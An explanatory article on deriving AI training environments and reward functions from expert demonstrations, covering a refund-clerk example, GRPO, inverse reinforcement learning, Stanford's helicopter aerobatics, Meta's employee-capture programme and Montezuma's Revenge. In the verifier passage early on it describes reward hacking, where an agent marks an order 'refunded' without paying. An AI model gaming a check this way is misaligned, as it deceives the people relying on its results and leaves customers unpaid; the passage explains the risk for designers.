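# Building training environments and reward functions for AI agents from expert demonstrations

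## What a training environment contains and what a recording of an expert can supply

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as moving a robot's arm, pressing keys in a game or clicking through an office application. Many agents learn by practice. They attempt the task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers usually build both the practice environment and the scoring rule by hand, but since the early 2000s researchers have also tried to derive them from expert demonstrations, which are recordings of competent people carrying out the task successfully. Each recording, also called a trace or a trajectory, stores, in order, what the person saw and did.

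### The parts of an environment

An environment is the system an agent practises in, including the scoring rule. In an invented example, a clerk at an online shop spends three minutes handling a complaint about a late order while software records the screen, mouse and keyboard. The clerk searches for order 1182, opens the courier's tracking page and sees that the parcel arrived five days after the promised date. The clerk then returns to the order page, opens the refund form, picks "late delivery" from a drop-down menu, types the full price of £40, submits the form and writes the customer a two-line apology.

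| Part of the environment | What it is | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything about the situation that affects what can happen next | The shop's database, the courier's records, today's date, the open pages |
| Observation | The portion of the state that reaches the agent | The text and images on the screen |
| Action | Something the agent can do at a given step | A click, a keystroke, a scroll |
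| Effects of actions | The rule that turns a state and an action into the next state | Submitting the form sends £40 and marks the order as refunded |
| Starting state | The situation in which an attempt begins | An open complaint and an order without a refund |
| Reward | A number for the attempt, or for a step of it | 1 for a correct refund, 0 for anything else |

The state can change while the observation stays the same. For example, if a colleague has already refunded order 1182 by telephone and the complaint page does not show telephone refunds, the clerk's screen looks the same, even though the right action has changed.

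Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error in such an environment. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t, and its policy, the rule for choosing actions, gives each available action a probability, written π(a | o_t). The agent takes an action a_t, the environment moves from state s_t to s_{t+1} with probability P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends. Training adjusts π to increase the average total reward per attempt. The agent learns only from this reward, not from labels marking each action right or wrong, and in office tasks the reward often comes once, at the end.

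For work on a computer, that score usually comes from a verifier, a program or model that decides whether the agent completed the task. A verifier for the refund could query the shop's database afterwards and return 1 if it finds a £40 payment to the right customer and no change to any other order. A cruder verifier would check only that the order's status field reads "refunded". An agent with editing rights could then change the field directly and pay nobody. Training may well reinforce this shortcut because it takes fewer steps than the refund form. Earning a high reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to measure is called reward hacking.

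### Learning from a group of attempts

Several recent systems that learn from recordings use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of RL that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024 for mathematics problems. The agent attempts the same task G times from the same starting state, and the verifier gives the attempts rewards r_1 to r_G. Each attempt then receives an advantage, which measures how it did against its own group:

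A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts at the refund succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely, but limits how far the policy can move in one update. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to predict the reward from a given situation. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computing time.

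Under this formula, if all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing, so the tasks have to be near the edge of its ability. The attempts also have to start from the same state, or one could score well merely because its order was easier. The reset, which returns the environment to a chosen starting state, therefore has to be exact and practical to run many thousands of times.

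### Copying the clerk and practising the clerk's job

The most direct way to use a recording is behaviour cloning, which requires no environment. It trains the policy to give the clerk's next action as high a probability as possible, given the screen at each moment in the recording. Developers often use it before RL, since an agent that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from.

The known weakness of behavioral cloning is drift. Suppose a cloned policy errs on 1% of steps when the screen resembles one from the recording. If the errors are independent, its chance of completing a fifty-step task without a mistake is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. In the remaining attempts, the agent reaches a state the expert never visited. For example, it might mistype the order number and get a page reading "no order found". The training data don't include that page or show how to leave it, so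 the next action is more likely to be wrong too. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if a cloned policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, its expected loss over T steps can grow with εT², compared with εT if errors did not compound.

One way to teach the agent to recover from mistakes is to ask the expert what to do in each state those mistakes lead to, if the expert is willing to keep answering. Another is to let the agent practice in an environment, where it can reach the "no order found" page, try a few actions and earn a reward once it gets back to a correct refund. It may also find a quicker route than the clerk's, which pure copying gives it no reason to look for. But someone has to build the "no order found" page, and the clerk's recording still doesn't show it. Building an environment from a demonstration therefore moves the gap from the agent's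 policy into the environment's software, where an engineer can at least inspect it and fill it.

### What three minutes of recording settle

The recording supplies the starting state better than any other part of the environment, because its first frames show a real complaint about a real order, but it captures only what appeared on the screen. The refund form's behavior depends on database rows that hold the payment method, the customer's earlier refunds, and the clerk's spending limit. A builder must invent rows that fit the video unless they can copy the database at the moment the recording starts.

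The recording shows the effects of only a dozen or so actions, each with the screen before it and the screen after. It shows that submitting £40 led to a confirmation page, but not whether £400 would have led to an error, a request for a manager's approval or a payment of £400, and an agent in training will eventually type £400. The builder has to decide how the replica responds to every action the agent can take. If the replica rejects absurd amounts and the real form pays them, the agent can learn to be careless about amounts in training and then lose real money when it uses the real form. Researchers call the closeness of the match between the replica and the real system fidelity, and it matters most for actions the recording doesn't show.

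The clerk in the recording found the order through the search box but could equally have gone through the customer's account. A reward for resembling the recording would penalize the second route, although it ends in the same refund. But a shop would presumably require some of the clerk's steps, such as checking the tracking page before issuing a refund. One demonstration is not enough to distinguish required steps from habits. Twenty demonstrations by different clerks help, because steps that vary between clerks are probably optional, but a step that all twenty share could still be a custom of the office.

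The order ended with a £40 refund, which the software accepted, but that is not evidence that a supervisor would have approved it or that a £10 voucher would have been wrong. The recording also contains no refusals, so a verifier built from it has one example of an acceptable result and none of an unacceptable one. The builder must therefore decide which differences from the recorded result matter. Presumably the verifier should allow the wording of the apology to vary but require the customer's name to stay the same.

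The recording gives the least information about why the clerk issued the refund. The clerk may refund every late order, or only those more than three days late, or anyone who complains, or anything under £50 because an argument would cost more. All of these rules would produce the same three minutes of video, but they would lead to different decisions on the next complaint, about a £300 order that came one day late. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts to recover such rules from behaviour by inferring a reward under which the expert's behaviour is nearly optimal. With rubrics, professionals write the rules down as weighted lists of criteria.

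### Why hand-built environments cost so much

The shop cannot let an untrained program practise on its live system, where its mistakes would pay out money or annoy customers. So engineers write a replica with an order database, a courier page, a refund form and a payment service that moves no real money. Resetting the replica must restore all of these together, along with the clock, because an order that is five days late today will be six days late tomorrow. Engineers also need to run many copies at once, since a single GRPO update on 64 tasks with eight attempts each requires 512 of them.

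The tasks also take work to create. An agent that practises only on order 1182 may learn to refund only that order. It also needs orders that came on time, orders a colleague has already refunded, customers who give the wrong number, and complaints where the right response is to refuse. Each of these needs its own starting data and verifier. The verifier must be tested on correct solutions its author did not foresee, which it may reject, and on shortcuts, which it may accept. This work requires people who know the job, and much of it is hard to automate for the same reason the job was.

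Wages give a rough idea of what it costs to write tasks and verifiers. People who train AI systems typically earn $20 to $200 an hour, according to an October 2026 broadcast of the CBS programme *60 Minutes* cited in Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). Doctors, lawyers and bankers are among those who write the tasks and grade the answers. If, for illustration, a task and its verifier took four hours to write and test, a thousand tasks would cost between $80,000 and $800,000 in pay, excluding the cost of building the replica shop.

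### Where the recordings come from

Recordings cost less when people produce them while doing something else. The ways of getting them also differ in how much the builder knows about the task. Paid demonstrators carry out set tasks while software logs what they do, so their recordings have a stated goal and a clear beginning and end, though the work is staged. App users who agree to have their sessions logged supply ordinary behaviour, but the builder has to work out what each user was trying to do. Some companies also collect finished work, such as spreadsheets, which shows the outcome of a task but little or nothing of how it was done. According to News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training*, OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors in January 2026 to upload presentations, spreadsheets and other products of their previous jobs, with confidential material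 removed.

Workplace capture goes furthest because it records real work as it happens. In April 2026, Meta began installing a tool called the Model Capability Initiative on its US employees' computers. The tool logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related applications and websites and took occasional screenshots, according to internal memos seen by Reuters and described in Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). According to one memo, the purpose was to improve Meta's models where they struggled to use a computer as people do, such as with drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts. Andy Stone, a spokesperson, said Meta would use the data only to train models, not to assess employees' performance.

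Staff doubted that the programme was so narrow. Jacobs writes in *Meta's AI training effort is capturing employee emails and browsing history* that the documents Reuters reviewed covered more than 200 applications and websites, as well as the contents of messages sent to US employees by colleagues abroad. Analyses circulated inside the company added code changes, browsing history and clipboard use. One employee expected the result to be "an AI that knows which dropdown to click" and what to do afterwards. Meta's spokesperson Dave Arnold called the claims "fundamentally inaccurate" but did not address the technical points, Jacobs notes. In the refund example, the dispute would be over whether a model learns to operate the menu or learns when "late delivery" is the right entry. Clicks and keystrokes are good evidence of how to operate the menu but much weaker evidence of which entry to choose,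 even when the screen contents are recorded too.

Employees at first had no way to opt out. More than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, and organisers feared that it would collect passwords, immigration documents and card details, according to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, which cites the BBC and Business Insider. Some also objected to helping build systems that could replace them, while Meta was preparing to lay off a tenth of its workforce. Meta responded by letting employees pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes and request exemptions, RTÉ's *Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* reported. In June, an engineer found that employees across the company could access the collected data, and Meta suspended the programme. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said a researcher had put the data in the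 wrong place and denied any outside intrusion, according to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*.

Accounts conflict on whether the recordings were ever used to train a model. Reuters journalists Paul and Rozen reported that on 2 July Bosworth told staff a review of the incident indicated that no employee data had been used in AI training. He also said any revival of the programme would be opt-in. According to NDTV, citing Business Insider, a Meta manager made the narrower claim that month that the company's latest models had not been trained on the data, while Bosworth told a July town hall that the data had proved more useful than Meta expected. These statements could all be true if researchers used the recordings in tests or side experiments, but Meta has not said that they did.

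In the interview that The Next Web covers, Bosworth said the programme had gathered too much of the same thing. He said variety matters far more than volume, because near-identical examples in effect collapse into one. This applies well beyond Meta. A thousand recordings of clerks refunding late orders through the same form would add little to the first. A recording of an order that came one day late would add more, as would one of a clerk refusing a refund or the form rejecting an amount. Such cases are rare in ordinary work, and a log of clicks does not mark them.

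How far a recording can replace a hand-built environment therefore depends on the details of each case. Whether the recording is of a pilot's flight or a programmer's bug fix, we need to know what people recorded, which parts of the environment the builders derived from it and which they added, what they checked those parts against, and what went wrong once an agent began to practise.

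## Helicopter aerobatics: inferring the reward from pilots' flights

The recording of the refund clerk doesn't show why the clerk paid. Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to try to fill that gap by inferring a reward from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in 2000. Over the following decade, Ng, his student Pieter Abbeel and their colleagues at Stanford applied IRL to simulated cars and then worked on radio-controlled helicopters, where a poor reward can end in a crash. Their helicopters eventually flew aerobatics more accurately than the pilot who had demonstrated them. But the researchers ultimately inferred the pilot's intended path from his flights and chose the penalties for leaving it themselves.

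### Too many rewards fit

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the researcher has the environment without its reward function, plus the expert's policy or a sample of the states it led to. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the expert acts optimally and characterised all the reward functions under which the expert's policy is optimal.

Their condition compares the values of states. Let V(s) be the total reward the expert can expect from state s onwards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. If the reward depends only on the state, the expert is optimal when this inequality holds for every state s and every action a:

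Σ P(s′ | s, a_E) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here a_E is the expert's action and the sums run over the possible next states s′. In words, the expert's action must lead to states worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action would lead to. The immediate reward does not appear because it is the same whichever action the expert takes. Oh shows this derivation in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

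If the reward is zero in every state, every V(s) is zero too, so both sides of the inequality are zero and it holds for any expert. A pilot who hovers and a pilot who crashes are then equally optimal. A reward of 5 in every state has the same effect. Even a sensible reward has countless equivalents, since multiplying it by any positive number changes no decision. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had shown in 1999 that a designer can also add a reward for moving towards some state and subtract it for moving away. With the right discounting, these adjustments cancel along every route and leave the best policy unchanged.

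Researchers therefore add a second requirement to choose among the rewards that fit. IISc's lecture notes *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* group Ng and Russell's choice with the maximum-margin methods, which favour a reward that makes the expert's behaviour beat the alternatives by a wide gap. This excludes the zero reward, under which there is no gap. But favouring a wide gap is a convention, because nothing in a recording shows that the expert's own reward has one. For example, a driver choosing between two almost equally good routes has a reward with a very narrow gap.

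### Matching the expert feature by feature

Abbeel and Ng found a way to perform as well as the expert without settling which reward is the true one. Their motivating example was highway driving. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that they could both drive but could not confidently write down a reward for driving well, because it would need exact weights for following distance, speed, lane changes and much else. They assumed that the reward has this form:

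R(s) = w · φ(s) = w_1 φ_1(s) + … + w_k φ_k(s)

Each feature φ_i(s) is a number between 0 and 1 that describes something about the state, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane. The engineer picks the features. The weights are unknown, but the vector w that contains them has a length of at most 1.

Every policy π then has a list of feature expectations, which are the discounted totals of each feature over an attempt:

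μ(π) = E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ]

A policy's expected total reward is w · μ(π), so if the learner's feature expectations equal the expert's, both earn the same expected reward whatever the weights are. If the feature expectations differ, the expected rewards differ by at most the length of w times the distance between the two vectors of feature expectations.

Suppose the reward for a helicopter flight is a weighted sum of two features, how close the helicopter stays to its target position and how jerky its control inputs are. The expert's feature values, scaled to averages per step, are (0.9, 0.2), and the learner's are (0.9, 0.5). The difference is (0, −0.3), so their average rewards can differ by at most 0.3 under any weight vector of length at most 1. Weights of (0.6, −0.8) give the expert 0.38 and the learner 0.14, a gap of 0.24. Weights of (0, −1) produce the full 0.3, and weights of (1, 0)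 produce no gap.

The method closes the distance in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every policy collected so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, use RL to find the best policy for those weights, estimate its feature expectations, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

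In the helicopter example, step 2 first yields the weights (0, −1), because the learner differs from the expert only in jerkiness. The best policy for those weights only has to keep the controls smooth, so it might let the helicopter drift away and score (0.3, 0.0). The next search has to find weights under which the expert beats both the jerky policy and the drifting one. Those weights are about (0.64, −0.77), which reward staying in place as well as flying smoothly, and the margin falls from 0.30 to 0.23. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner's attempts so far. Adversarial versions of IRL later extended this idea to neural networks.

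When the loop stops, for any weights the expert might have had, the collection contains at least one policy whose total reward is within ε of the expert's. Which policy that is depends on the unknown weights. An engineer can inspect the candidates and pick one, or the agent can draw one at random at the start of each attempt, with probabilities that bring the average features as close as possible to the expert's. After two rounds of the example, drawing the jerky policy three times in four and the drifting policy once in four gives average features of roughly (0.75, 0.38). Further rounds would bring the average closer to the expert's. However, an agent can match the expert's averages this way even if none of its individual flights resembles the expert's.

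Abbeel and Ng also proved how many demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's features. For k features and a failure probability of δ, the number is

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

With ten features and γ = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10 in total. By the formula, about 12,000 demonstrations are always enough to come within 1 of the expert with 95% probability, but Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer in practice. On a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, where a few regions carried rewards and 30% of moves did not go as intended, their method approached the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations. A policy that copied the expert's action in squares the expert had visited and moved randomly elsewhere needed many more.

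For their driving test, one of the two researchers gave a single two-minute demonstration of each of five driving styles in a simulator. Some styles were deliberately dangerous, and the car always went faster than the surrounding traffic. The simulation's 15 features described the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, the researchers chose a policy for each style by inspection. The collision figures below are roughly shares of driving time.

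| Driving style | Collisions in the demonstration | Collisions under the learned policy | Inferred weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
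| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The policies reproduced the styles, and most of the weights have the sign one would expect. In the last row, however, the inferred reward function slightly rewards collisions, although the driver was indifferent to them. Abbeel and Ng stated that their guarantee covers performance and that the method may never recover the expert's actual reward.

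### Choosing among explanations that fit equally well

Feature matching has its own ambiguity. An expert who spends half of each trip in the left lane has the same lane averages as an agent that tosses a coin before each trip and stays in one lane the whole way. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that many policies, and many mixtures of policies, match the same averages, and that the earlier work offered no principle for choosing between them.

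Their principle was to choose the distribution over whole paths that has the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as it can while still matching the expert's features. Any other choice would build in a preference for some paths that the features do not justify. When actions have predictable effects, the result is

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where ζ is a path, f_ζ is the sum of the features along it, θ holds the reward weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f_ζ) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. If three routes to the airport have rewards of −10, −11 and −13, a driver takes them with probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4%.

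The researcher fits the weights by raising the probability of the paths the expert took. Each step moves θ in the direction of the expert's average features minus the features the current model predicts. If the expert uses motorways more than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. When the difference reaches zero, the features match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies. One pass backwards from the destinations gives the probability of each action in each state, and one pass forwards gives the expected number of visits to each state, so the computation does not have to list every path.

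This also rules out the zero reward in most cases. With zero weights, each of the three airport routes would have a probability of one third, so a driver who takes one of them on 71% of trips is evidence against that explanation. However, the formula adds an assumption about how people fall short of the optimum, namely that mistakes become exponentially rarer as they lose more reward. Some ambiguity about the reward also remains, because adding the same amount to every route's reward cancels out in the division by Z.

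Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS units recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. The model learned from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted routes for the remaining 7,403, given only the start and the destination. Its most likely route overlapped with the driver's for 78.8% of the distance on average, compared with 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route and 75.3% for a maximum-margin method. These gains are modest, and predicting routes well is only limited evidence that the weights capture what the drivers cared about.

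The probabilities should cover whole paths, because a rival model that applied the exponential rule to each turn separately can favor one route over equally good ones. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turn. The turn-by-turn model gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, only because of where the roads fork. The whole-path model fitted the taxi drivers' routes better.

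The formula needs an approximation when actions have random effects, as they do for a helicopter in wind. A later version, based on causal entropy, makes each choice depend only on what the expert could have known at that moment. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called this version the most popular formulation of IRL.

### From reward weights to an intended path

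*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) used a reward with 24 features, including squared errors in position, speed and orientation and the squared size of the control inputs. The team recorded a pilot flying a real helicopter and ran Abbeel and Ng's IRL loop, but the intermediate weights were "often unsafe to fly". The drifting policy in the two-feature example suggests a likely reason. An intermediate weight vector rewards correcting the learner's latest fault, and a policy that optimises it fully can neglect everything else, which is harmless in a simulator but can be dangerous on a real helicopter.

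The researchers adjusted the reward weights by hand. They compared the helicopter's flight with the pilot's, found the features that differed most, and raised or lowered the weights on those features until the two flights were similar. They spent about an hour choosing the penalties for the flip. The helicopter completed flips, rolls and two kinds of funnel, in which it circles sideways with its nose or tail pointing at the centre. No autonomous helicopter had done these before. But the flips and rolls were at a novice's level, and the team had also written the target path for each manoeuvre by hand.

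Specifying that path was the next obstacle, because a hand-drawn flip may require the helicopter to move in ways its engine and rotor cannot produce. In a manoeuvre called the tic-toc, the helicopter swings back and forth with its tail towards the ground, like an upside-down pendulum, and its pitch, thrust and sideways motion depend on one another. The team tried repeatedly to specify a tic-toc by hand and failed every time.

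For *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) asked an expert pilot, Garett Oku, for about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre or airshow and typically kept the five or so best. None was perfect, but Oku erred differently each time, so together the flights contained information about the path he was aiming for.

Simple averaging would not recover that path. If the helicopter is upside down after 0.5 seconds in one flip and after 0.7 seconds in another, an average taken at 0.6 seconds blends two different stages of the manoeuvre. The average of two flyable paths may also be unflyable. The researchers therefore treated the intended path as a hidden sequence z_t and each demonstration as a distorted recording of it:

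z_{t+1} = f(z_t) + b_t + noise

y_j = z_{τ(j)} + d_j + noise

The first equation keeps the intended path consistent with the physics. The function f is a rough model of how the helicopter moves, and b_t corrects the model's errors at that point of the manoeuvre. In the second equation, y_j is the j-th moment of a demonstration, and τ(j) is the corresponding moment of the intended path. This index can advance by one, two or three steps at a time, so a demonstration can run faster or slower than the intended path. The term d_j allows for the helicopter's slow drift across the field, which random noise would describe badly.

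Neither the intended path nor the alignment is known at the start, so the algorithm alternates between estimating them. It starts with a provisional alignment and estimates the path using a Kalman smoother, a standard method for estimating a moving object's state from noisy measurements. It then finds the best alignment of each demonstration to that path using dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition. It repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. Abbeel and colleagues had no proof that this reaches the best answer, but it worked well on their flights.

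The researchers also added advice about the maneuvers, such as that a flip should stay in one place and a loop should lie in a vertical plane. The algorithm treated each piece of advice as another noisy measurement of the intended path. In the first airshow, the inferred loops were rounder than any the pilot had flown, and more alike, although nobody had specified that loops should be round.

The inferred path supplied most of the reward. The researchers themselves chose the rest, a penalty for deviating from the path. Many different penalties worked, probably because the helicopter could fly the inferred path and so rarely had to trade one error against another. The weights that had been hard to find in 2006 mattered less once the target path was right.

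### Learning the helicopter's physics from the same pilot

A practice environment also needs the effects of actions, and no textbook formula predicts a helicopter's motion accurately from its dimensions. A common way to learn these effects is to let the agent explore states it knows little about. On a helicopter that would mean crashes, so the Stanford team let the pilot do the exploring. Twenty minutes of his flying, recorded 100 times a second and including sudden movements of each control stick, were enough for a baseline model. It predicts each acceleration from the current state and the controls. Leaving out the terms for rotation, the vertical part is

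vertical acceleration = A × vertical speed + gravity + C × collective control + D + noise

where the collective control sets the pitch of the rotor blades, and the researchers fit A, C and D to the flight data.

The model worked well for hovering and gentle flight. In aerobatics, its errors in vertical acceleration reached 3g, because a helicopter stirs up air that pushes back on it, and the model's state did not include the air. Measuring the airflow was impractical. But the pilot flew the same manoeuvre several times, and when the researchers aligned the flights, the errors occurred at the same points in each. They could then fit a separate correction for each moment of the manoeuvre, giving the most weight to data recorded within a second or two of that moment.

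The resulting simulator is accurate only close to the path the pilot flew. An agent practising on the refund form would sooner or later type £400, but the helicopter's controller has little reason to stray, because the reward penalises every step away from the path. An agent free to find its own route to a goal would have no such penalty to keep it where the simulator is accurate.

Once the team had the path, penalty and physics model, they could compute the best policy directly instead of running thousands of trial attempts. They used the linear quadratic regulator, an established method for quadratic penalties and nearly linear physics. The helicopter's ground computer repeated this calculation 20 times a second over a two-second horizon. After each real flight, the team could add the new data to the physics model and recompute the controller.

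### What the helicopters flew

The 2010 experiments included two complete airshows, in which the helicopter went from one manoeuvre to the next without stopping to recover. On its first attempt at the first airshow, its root-mean-square distance from the intended path was 3.29 metres. After the team added the helicopter's own flight data to the physics model, the error fell to 1.75 metres. The spread in position during rolls was about 2.3 metres, half that of the earlier controller with its hand-written path. The helicopter performed the tic-toc successfully on the first try. Oku agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

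Another test was autorotation, the emergency landing that pilots use after engine failure. As the helicopter falls, the air flowing past the rotor keeps it turning, and the pilot uses the rotor's stored energy to slow down just above the ground. The controller landed gently all 25 times. For the critical slowing phase, the researchers used their own knowledge of what a landing should achieve to improve on the pilot's best demonstration, stretching it in time so that the helicopter would end with no forward speed.

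The chaos manoeuvre differed more from the recorded flights. The helicopter flips in place while spinning about its vertical axis at around 320 degrees per second, which only exceptional pilots can do. Oku demonstrated plain flips. The researchers then removed the direction of the nose from the model and the penalty, so that the controller tracked only the tilt of the rotor, and added the spin separately. This applied the skill from the flips to a manoeuvre nobody had demonstrated, but it worked only because the researchers decided which parts of the flip mattered.

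These results are strong, but they cover a narrow class of tasks. The helicopter practised the manoeuvre it would later fly, the pilot could judge the outcome, and real flights exposed errors in the simulator within minutes. Abbeel and colleagues offered no formal guarantee of robustness beyond that of the underlying control method. As evidence of robustness, they relied on many successful flights, including some in winds of about 20 miles an hour.

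### Behaviour alone does not settle the reward

The algorithm that inferred Oku's path had to separate his intentions from his mistakes. If he drifted two metres downwind during a flip, that could be a mistake or how he likes to fly. The researchers relied on assumptions to decide. Their model treats differences between flights as error and attributes slow changes of position to drift, and they also gave the algorithm the advice that a flip stays in place. If Oku repeated a fault in every flight and no advice covered it, the algorithm would have included it in the intended path.

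Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They split the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions, mistakes included. Observation reveals only the two combined, so the same flight could come from a skilled pilot who wants a clean flip, from a pilot who wants nothing and moves the sticks by habit, or from a perfectly irrational pilot who wants the opposite of a clean flip and fails at it every time. More recordings do not help, because all three explanations predict the same flights.

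Choosing the simplest explanation also fails, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. One can easily turn a description of the behaviour into a description of one of the absurd pairs, for example by rewarding the pilot for doing exactly what the pilot does. Such a pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest explanation that fits, and may well be simpler than the true one, which has to describe human desires and errors separately. People avoid this problem in daily life because they share assumptions about one another, such as that a pilot who crashes did not want to.

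A roughly correct assumption does not always give a roughly correct reward. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied this mathematically in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and a 2024 sequel on how sensitive the inferred reward is to wrong assumptions. Some errors are harmless. For example, in a standard model where people choose better actions more often, a wrong guess about how consistent they are does not change how the inferred reward ranks policies. But a wrong discount factor, or a wrong model of the environment's physics, can change the ranking badly even when the error is small.

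For example, an expert can choose between an outcome worth 1 now and an outcome worth 2 in ten steps. If the expert discounts by 10% per step, the later outcome is worth 2 × 0.9^10, or about 0.70, so the expert takes the first. A researcher who assumes that the expert does not discount will conclude that the second outcome is worth less than 1. An agent trained on that reward will choose the first outcome even when both are available immediately, while the expert would choose the second.

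A wrong reward can be harmless if the agent works in the situations the expert faced, because the agent can still match the expert's features. It becomes a problem when someone uses it in new situations, and being able to do that is the main reason to infer a reward rather than copy the expert's policy.

### Varied situations, chosen features and further questions

Recording the expert in varied situations removes some of the ambiguity. A clerk who refunds a £300 order that came one day late cannot be following a rule that limits refunds to £50. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved more generally in 2021 that if the expert's choices follow a maximum-entropy model, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. The taxi study used this kind of variety, since each destination made a slightly different task and one set of weights had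 to fit them all.

The theorem assumes that the researcher already knows how the expert's choices depend on the reward, which is the assumption in dispute. Varied recordings remove coincidences but not systematic errors. If taxi drivers wrongly believed that left turns were slow, they would avoid them on the way to every destination, and each new trip would make the mistaken belief look more like a dislike of left turns. Variety therefore helps most with experts whose errors are small and irregular, as Oku's seem to have been.

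Restricting the features also narrows the range of possible reward functions. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, the algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they specified in advance which regions carried any reward. But if the features miss part of the reward, an agent could match the expert on every listed feature and still do worse. For example, if the features fail to capture up to 0.05 of the reward per step and γ is 0.9, the omitted part can total up to 0.5 for each policy, so the agent could fall short of the expert by as much as 1.

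The reward for the 2006 helicopter had a fault of this type. The first controllers scored well on the listed errors, but on the real machine they switched the controls rapidly between high and low values and flew badly. The team added a penalty for changing the controls from one step to the next. This worked for funnels but interfered with flips, which need quick changes, so the team limited the penalty to unplanned changes. The pilot's recordings already contained his smooth control movements, but the researchers noticed that smoothness belonged in the reward only after they had flown a controller without it.

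The remaining option is to ask the expert more questions. In the helicopter work, the advice that a flip should stay in place added information that more recordings could not, because every real flip drifts. An expert can also reject an attempt, which gives information missing from a collection of successful flights. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, an answer is still only behaviour, so using it means assuming that the expert understands the question and answers sincerely. For a pilot describing a flip, this is much safer than assuming that he intended every movement of his hands.

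The limit is more likely to be what experts can put into words. Oku's advice concerned the shape of a manoeuvre, which is easy to describe. A full reward would also have to include how many centimetres of drift are as bad as one abrupt movement of the stick. Abbeel and Ng turned to demonstrations because they could not give the equivalent numbers for their own driving.

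## Montezuma's Revenge: starting practice from states an expert reached

The helicopter researchers had to work out what to reward. A video game already has a score, but an agent that presses buttons at random may play for hours without earning a point. *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from 1984, became the standard example of this problem. A demonstration can help even if the agent doesn't imitate it. The demonstration passes through situations that are closer and closer to success, and the agent can start practicing from any of them.

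### Why random play almost never scores

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through underground chambers full of traps and collects keys and diamonds. The player earns no points until the explorer gets a key in the first room. To reach it, the explorer must go down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018) report in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that uniformly random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps.

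Suppose, to simplify, that the route consists of five decisions and an untrained agent gets each one right one time in four. Starting from the beginning, it gets all five right about once in 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 tries, and it learns nothing from the failures before that. If a recording lets the agent start just before the last decision, it needs four tries on average to get that one right. The start then moves back by one decision, and the agent needs about four more tries because only one decision is new. Learning all five this way takes about 20 tries. With ten decisions, it would take about 40 tries, compared with more than a million when starting from the beginning.

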